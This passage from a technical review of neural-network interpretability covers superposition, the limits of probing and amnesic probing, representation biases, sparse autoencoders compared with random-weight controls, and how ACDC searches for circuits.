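The token directions in these models must overlap to some extent, because the models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. But the 1/m pattern doesn't show that training arranged the directions well, since random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The evidence that more superposition lowers the loss comes from the toy model, where the researchers could vary the amount of superposition. They also measured directions at the output, not polysemantic neurons.

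The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made their toy networks more monosemantic, but *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) cites observations that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow. Both findings can be right, because a larger language model probably learns more features, whereas the toy networks always had 512. Wang and colleagues take the trend as a reason to suppress monosemantic neurons during training to improve performance.

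*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference, and counts the layer as being in superposition if it has fewer. The study used this measure to test a prediction from the toy models that training a network to resist adversarial attacks should reduce superposition. Adversarial training did reduce it when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but when capacity was abundant, the network represented more features instead. The measure depends on a sparse autoencoder, which has its own problems.

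Some apparent polysemanticity is partly an artefact of the method used to detect it. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers may seem to combine two unrelated concepts when it is only responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Uses of the same word with different meanings consistently produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the same-meaning pairs.

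When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, about 10 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic no longer qualified. They describe the correction as conservative, so the true share may be higher. The same effect could also explain some of the interference that language models share, because the models learn many of the same ambiguous words.

None of these studies distinguishes sharing that saves space from sharing that arose by chance in a large model. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open which kind is more common in real networks and whether researchers could tell them apart from the final weights alone.

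### What it would cost to remove the sharing

If most sharing is incidental, developers could make neurons easier to interpret by changing the initialization or the penalty, without increasing the loss. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest repairing a trained network by duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Each copy might then take over one of the features. They have not reported trying this, but it could also help show why the neuron was shared. The extra neuron should lower the loss if the cause was lack of space, whereas features that shared a neuron by chance could separate with little or no improvement.

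If neurons are shared mostly to save space, removing the sharing could hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues expect a large loss for a fixed number of neurons, because language models have many very rare features. As with attention sinks, though, the effect of removal depends on the architecture. A network that computed only its active neurons could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones and use about the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE do this in part, by running only some of their specialised subnetworks for each token.

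The difference also matters for tracing circuits. When two features overlap, the weights can connect one of them to later parts of the network that use only the other. These connections are byproducts even if training selected the overlap itself because it was useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining how a model works in general.

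## Information that can be read out but is not used

Interference between overlapping features can carry information to parts of a network that do not use it, and a probe trained on the activations there may still find it. Many early studies took a probe's accuracy in predicting a property as a sign that the network relied on that property. Work from 2019 and 2020 showed that a probe can succeed because the probe itself learned the task, or because the network carries information that it never uses.

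### What a probe's accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes had to name each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

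accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, for a selectivity of 26. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the linear probe's success is much better evidence about ELMo. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to ten neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

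*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with this measure. It tested a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This result made the probe look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word it is assigned to, and a language model's activations usually contain information about which word that is. A high score on random labels may therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe.

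Even a selective probe shows only that the information is there. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63 and 64 per cent.

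In an artificial version of the task, the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance. As the researchers made the networks smaller, accuracy on the task stayed the same but the probe's accuracy fell. This is consistent with the information about the c being a byproduct, since nothing in the loss removes harmless information and a large network has room to keep it.

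### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe on the activations that feed BERT's word prediction, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

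| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

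Probes easily detect phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Parts of speech clearly matter for its predictions. The evidence that grammatical relations matter is much weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt prediction, though six is a small sample.

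BERT was right 94 per cent of the time in these tests because it could see the word it had to predict, but it was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2, both slightly below the results for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore contribute slightly to the task BERT was trained on. A researcher who wants to know why training produced a feature should test it on the kind of input used to compute the training loss. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, in which case the last layer would contain information left over from that computation.

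### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them to two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have learned only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

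Researchers now usually want an intervention as well as a probe. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance and the most recent unclosed bracket. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the unclosed bracket destroyed performance. The two interventions differ, so the comparison isn't quite even, but the result for depth and distance doesn't depend on that comparison.

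Other studies have found mismatches between what probes can read and what the network uses in larger models, and in both directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images, a probe on the full activations performed near its maximum at every layer, but the causal effect was largest at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the object tokens did affect the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a network lacks or ignores the information.

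The result of an ablation also depends on what is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction can't show whether a property is necessary. In the amnesic probing of BERT, for example, erasing information about where phrases start took 18 rounds of training a probe and removing what it found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as ablating features chosen partly by how they activate.

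### Equal use, unequal strength

Besides overrating information that a network doesn't use, researchers can overlook information that it does use, because networks represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to how the network uses them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, textures and colours. Before training, a linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less well and texture worst. Training a network to classify images by one of these features made that feature easier to read and the others harder, though the probe still read them with above-chance accuracy. When colour and shape both predicted the right answer perfectly, the network mostly represented colour, and when shape and texture both did, it mostly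 represented shape. In both cases it favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training.

In another experiment, networks with 32 binary inputs relied more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. The easy feature, which a single linear layer could compute, matched the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the hard feature, which required a nonlinear combination of inputs.

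In these experiments the features were competing predictors of a single answer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1). The two features were statistically independent, and the network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on unseen data.

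The researchers then measured how much each feature contributed to the activations in the layer just before the output:

share of variance = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variance)

A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

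The network can still use both equally well. Suppose the easy feature moves one activation up or down by 3, and the hard feature moves another up or down by 1. If each feature is present half the time, their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total. But if the output layer gives the second activation three times as much weight, both outputs will be equally clear. An intervention confirmed that the trained network used both features. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction reversed every answer about that feature and none about the other, and the hard feature required a smaller push.

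Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but remained. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for example, a network can compute "X or Y" and exclude "both", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, and the variance spreads over them. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted the variance for every pattern of the hard feature's inputs, in addition to training that feature first.

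Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. This is partly because a feature that is present with probability p and shifts an activation by d contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d², which is 0.09d² for the rare feature and 0.25d² for the common one. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance at the output layer.

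The direction of the bias varies. Some ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which silences random neurons during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't recover every feature's importance by applying one standard correction to its strength. The tasks were artificial, though Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible results from ResNets trained on ImageNet.

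### How variance and similarity mislead

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In one of the small networks, the first two components were enough to decode the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. A plot of the first two components would suggest that the network computes only something trivial.

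Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis measures how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences with another network's. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature scored as very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. In the later experiments, two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. High similarity between networks trained from different random seeds, which resembles convergence in biology, may therefore show mainly that the networks share their simplest features.

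Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to be biased in this way too, because training rewards reconstructing the activations with little squared error. Leaving out a feature that explains 5 per cent of the variance adds at most 5 per cent of the variance to that error, however much the network's behaviour depends on that feature. They infer this bias from the training objective and did not test for it in a trained autoencoder.

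Ignoring variance would not help, since most of what remains may be noise. In the two-feature network, the output layer can respond to at most two directions in the activations, so all the others are irrelevant to its behaviour. Interventions can separate the directions that affect behaviour from those that don't, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased methods. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) recommend first describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers notice when the features they have found don't account for all of it.

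Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of a system using information that an observer can't read. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is encrypted too. A linear probe would find nothing, although each step depends on the hidden information. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason networks tend to use more readable formats.

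### The same picture from two histories

If the order of learning affects how strongly a network represents features, it may also affect how the network is organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had reached the same output by different routes. Each network draws a single picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Because the coordinates are the only input, the researchers could also draw every neuron's complete response as a picture.

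Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which of 15 would be the parents of the next generation. One lineage produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into an ordinary layered one. They then took a second network with the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

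In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, hardly anything was symmetric before the output layer, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture. The researchers call this organisation fractured, because separate parts do the same job on the left and right, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

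"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" attributes much of the difference between the evolved skull network and the one trained by gradient descent to history. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes built on the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was only trained to match the finished picture, and its loss was the same whether it computed the two sides together or separately. But the order of learning was not the only difference, since the evolved network also grew from a small one and people selected its ancestors. In earlier experiments with the same evolutionary algorithm, networks evolved towards a fixed target picture had more neurons and connections than the original networks, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm.

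The researchers tested the objection that the trained network might be orderly along directions other than its individual neurons. They analysed its principal components and changed its weights along random directions, and it still looked disordered. It also looked disordered with ordinary ReLU neurons in place of the unusual ones that Picbreeder used.

A harder objection is that a network that has to draw only one picture doesn't need to generalise. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and reusing one method across many cases can lower its loss. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified solution, as sometimes happens in grokking, but they haven't tested this. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural and partly out of date. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, and GPT-4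 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may answer correctly and still be fractured inside. That is possible, but only evidence from inside large models can settle whether they are fractured. The skull example does show that identical behaviour can come from very different internal parts.

### Is an unused encoding a representation?

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether information that a system never uses represents anything. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three conceptions of representation that suit different purposes.

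On the most permissive conception of representation, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. The letter c in the artificial strings would qualify, and so would a person's heart rate, as a representation of excitement. This conception also leaves no room for error. If a brain region responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it represents "face or socket", so its response to a socket is not a mistake.

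A second conception requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, or to be in a format that the system could use. Information can meet either condition without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about an object's identity, but the brain can act on it only after much more processing. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format even though texture doesn't help the rat find food. Linear probes test for a usable format, on the assumption that later layers can read whatever a linear classifier can.

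The third conception counts only states that affect later processing or behaviour, which corresponds to causal-role function. Some of its supporters also require that a process of selection established this role, which corresponds to selected function. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer would meet the second conception but not the third, at least when the input words are unmasked. Amnesic probing can support the claim that a state has a causal role, but it provides little evidence about whether selection established that role.

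Baker and colleagues don't choose between these conceptions, but they point out that use alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate what exactly it represents. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) adopt a practical standard, which requires that researchers can reliably read the information and that changing it alters behaviour as expected. This seems right for explaining what a network does now. But a developer who plans to train the network further has reason to care about unused information too, because the network may start using it for a new task.

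## Sparse autoencoder features in untrained networks

Unlike a probe, which can find only properties a researcher thought of in advance, a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into thousands of directions without a researcher specifying what to look for. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. But autoencoders also find nameable directions in networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Being able to name a direction is therefore not enough to show that a trained network computes with it, though researchers often took it as a sign of this.

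### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations collected from the network they want to study. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into m numbers z. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

W, b and c are adjustable, and so are the directions d₁ to dₘ, which make up the dictionary. The loss is the average of

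‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours using few directions at a time. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the z values and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild them exactly with z values of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 7λ. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds them exactly, with one z value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that match recurring combinations of activations. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero z values. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

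Researchers call the entries of z "latents". Many also call them "features", which assumes that each one matches a feature of the network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the method to undo superposition in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, so that features that overlapped in the neurons could each have their own direction.

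### Labels and scores

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. In the original method, the model estimated the activation at every token, and the score was the correlation between its estimates and the real activations. In a cheaper version called fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall where the latent is active. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents in GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier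 methods.

A high interpretability score once seemed to be evidence about the network, because the autoencoder's loss rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction, not meaning. If thousands of latents still had clear meanings, a natural explanation was that the network organised its activations in those terms and its later layers used them.

But text has meaningful structure too, and the later layers do not affect the score. Bricken and colleagues recognised that latents might reflect only the training text, so they trained an autoencoder on a copy of their transformer with the entries of every weight matrix shuffled. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure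 than the text alone provides.

### The same analysis on random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study used automatic scores and compared five versions of each network. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same kind of check on image-highlighting methods in 2018.

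| Version | What differs from the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | Weights from before the first training step |
| Randomized | All weights redrawn, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Randomized except embeddings | The same, but with the trained input and output vectors for tokens |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random input vector every time a token occurs |

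They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on several layers of each version, and scored 100 latents per autoencoder. In Pythia 6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The random networks scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The random networks' reconstruction quality was also generally closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's.

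The paper reports individual scores for a few randomly sampled latents of Pythia 6.9B. In layers 0 to 16, the ten from the trained network average 0.92, the ten from the network with only its embeddings left intact average 0.83, and the ten from the noise control average 0.51. Ten latents are too few to measure the gap, but they show that latents in a random network can score high. One that responds to the word "record" scores 0.97. A latent in the trained network responds to the company name Procter & Gamble but scores only 0.71, because the labelling model described it as responding to short fragments of words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that such scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and the interpretability of the latent.

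Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that separated the networks better. They took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy

−Σ pₜ log pₜ

is zero if the latent responds to one token and grows as its activation spreads over more. In the trained network, entropy rose with depth, whereas in the random networks it tended to stay low. It was high throughout the noise control, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and a high score, such as one in layer 20 that responded to parts of many surnames and scored 0.90. An average score hides this difference because single-token latents are so easy to describe.

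Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than the initial network, before training, did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the overall size of the trained weights. That size results from training, so the initial network is the cleaner control.

### Structure that a random network passes on

A latent that responds to "record" in a random network reflects real information in the activations about which token is present, because the network gives each token a fixed vector. In the noise control, where tokens have no fixed vectors, the scores fall to chance even though the weights are fully trained.

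Random weights can also preserve more complicated structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, with most of the z values at zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same values, so an autoencoder may be able to recover them even if the layer has learned nothing. Real layers are also nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks. Even when the input had no sparse structure, the output was easier to reconstruct from a few latents than the input. Random networks may thus create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

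These latents are better described as byproducts of the text and the architecture than as artefacts of the method. The artefact arises when researchers infer from a high score that the network learned something. The risk of making that mistake depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

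### Randomizing parts of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and judged its reconstructions by the share of variance they explained.

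When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Frequencies differed by a factor of up to 20,000, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' prediction of a bias against low-variance features, such as rare ones.

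Even when all features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well using directions that don't match the true features.

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers built three handicapped autoencoders:

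1. One has a decoder fixed at random directions, so only the encoder can learn when to use each direction.
2. Another has an encoder fixed at random weights. Training can adjust the decoder and the threshold for activation, but not which property of the activations a latent measures.
3. The third has a decoder that can move only a limited distance. After every training step, the researchers pull back any direction whose cosine similarity with its random starting value has fallen below 0.8.

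They trained these autoencoders and ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. On one layer of Gemma, the best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The table gives the other results for a TopK variant on the same layer.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
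| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing tests how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. The random decoder keeps about 87 per cent of the full autoencoder's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the city's language, French.

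The best baseline depends on the measure, and none matches the trained autoencoders on all of them. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baselines are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that start, which leaves plenty of room to learn. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the baseline still scored 0.64 on sparse probing and 0.68 on causal editing. The interpretability score has a related weakness. It depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder was free to learn in the baselines with a restricted decoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

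The causal editing results are less informative for the other layer of Gemma and for Llama. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In these settings every autoencoder, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

### Do separate runs find the same features?

If a dictionary matched the network's own features, separately trained autoencoders should find the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as the same feature only if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

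| Autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2 per cent shared | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 28.4 per cent shared | 41.1 | 47.3 |

The autoencoder trained on the least data performed nearly as well on reconstruction and sparse probing as the one trained on 500 million tokens. Two autoencoders can therefore perform about equally well on these tests while sharing few features. In one moderately similar pair of latents, the one from the smaller run responded to medical words and the other to mathematics and code.

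Even these figures may overstate the agreement. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance among at least 16,384 latents. The runs therefore probably began from the same random weights, and some of the similarity may come from that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues observed that 5 per cent of the way through training, most decoder directions had hardly moved, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86.

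More data would make the dictionaries converge if there were a single best dictionary and training reliably found it. Ghosh and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but there may be no single best dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually, but together they occupied low-dimensional spaces that also recurred.

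For example, one run might represent a four-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another could use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is ½ or −½, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features, although both sets span the same space. If a latent fails to reproduce, that is therefore evidence against its particular direction, but the network may still use the space it lies in.

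### Stronger tests

Neither set of random controls shows that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and both research groups say so. Bricken and colleagues relied most on testing whether changing a latent has the effect on the output that its label predicts. The autoencoder receives only one layer's activations, so its training does not make this test easier to pass, and the text alone cannot explain a match between the predicted and actual effects.

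Their best-known example is a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate this latent. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers held it at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script, even when the prompt was just the numbers 1 to 10. A transformer trained from another seed had a latent whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. The researchers chose this example partly because it was easy to test, so it doesn't show how many latents would pass these tests.

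This test is stricter than causal editing, in which researchers train a mask to select whichever latents make the edit work. Running the same test on single latents from the partly random autoencoders would be useful. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes another version of the test, predicting a latent's effect from the weights that connect it to the rest of the model and then checking the prediction by ablation.

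Researchers can also mistake real features for artefacts. Some latents are active on more than 10 or even 50 per cent of tokens, which looks like a fault in a method designed to find sparse features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents reflect real properties of the model, such as a token's position in the text.

### Artefact before function

A claim about what a latent is for assumes that the latent corresponds to something in the network. Researchers should therefore first rule out an artefact by repeating the analysis on the untrained network, with a partly random autoencoder, and with other seeds. They should then test whether the latent has a causal role before asking whether training produced the feature because of that role.

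ENCODE skipped the first of these steps when it defined function, because it had no random DNA for comparison. This control is feasible for a language model. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of their largest model, whether its weights were random or trained. Researchers who lack a model's initial weights can draw new random ones.

A latent that also appears in the untrained network may still pass the test for a causal role. For example, the trained model may well use a direction that identifies the current token, even if random weights would have provided a similar one. If later layers learned to read a direction that existed before training, that direction is a co-opted part, and an explanation of the model's behaviour should include it.

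## Duplicate circuits and self-repair

Separate searches for a circuit can give different results on the same network, as can separately trained autoencoders. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circuit extracted for rare words can differ from one extracted for common words even when the two don't reflect separate mechanisms. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, and a search may return only some of them. Because of this redundancy, ablating a working part may also have little effect, since the rest of the network can compensate.

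### How ACDC finds a circuit

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching one component after another. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023 to automate the search. It treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output from the residual stream. The graph for Pythia 410M has 80,581 edges.

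Like activation patching, ACDC compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. It goes through the edges and replaces what each one carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t and q(t) is the probability that the pruned model gives it. If cutting an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves that edge out for the rest of the search. The edges that remain are the circuit.

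Each cut changes the network in which ACDC tests the next edge, so the order can matter. Suppose heads a and b both output 1 when they find the answer, and a later neuron combines them:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The output y is 1 if either head, a or b, is active and 0 if neither is. Normally both are active. Removing a leaves y at 1, so ACDC deletes a. Removing b would then lower y to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If the search had started with b, it would have kept a instead. The two search orders therefore produce circuits with no head in common, although the network and the task are the same.

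The example also shows how ablation can miss a functional component. The output depends entirely on the two heads, but a researcher who removed one at a time would see no change either time and might conclude that neither matters.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

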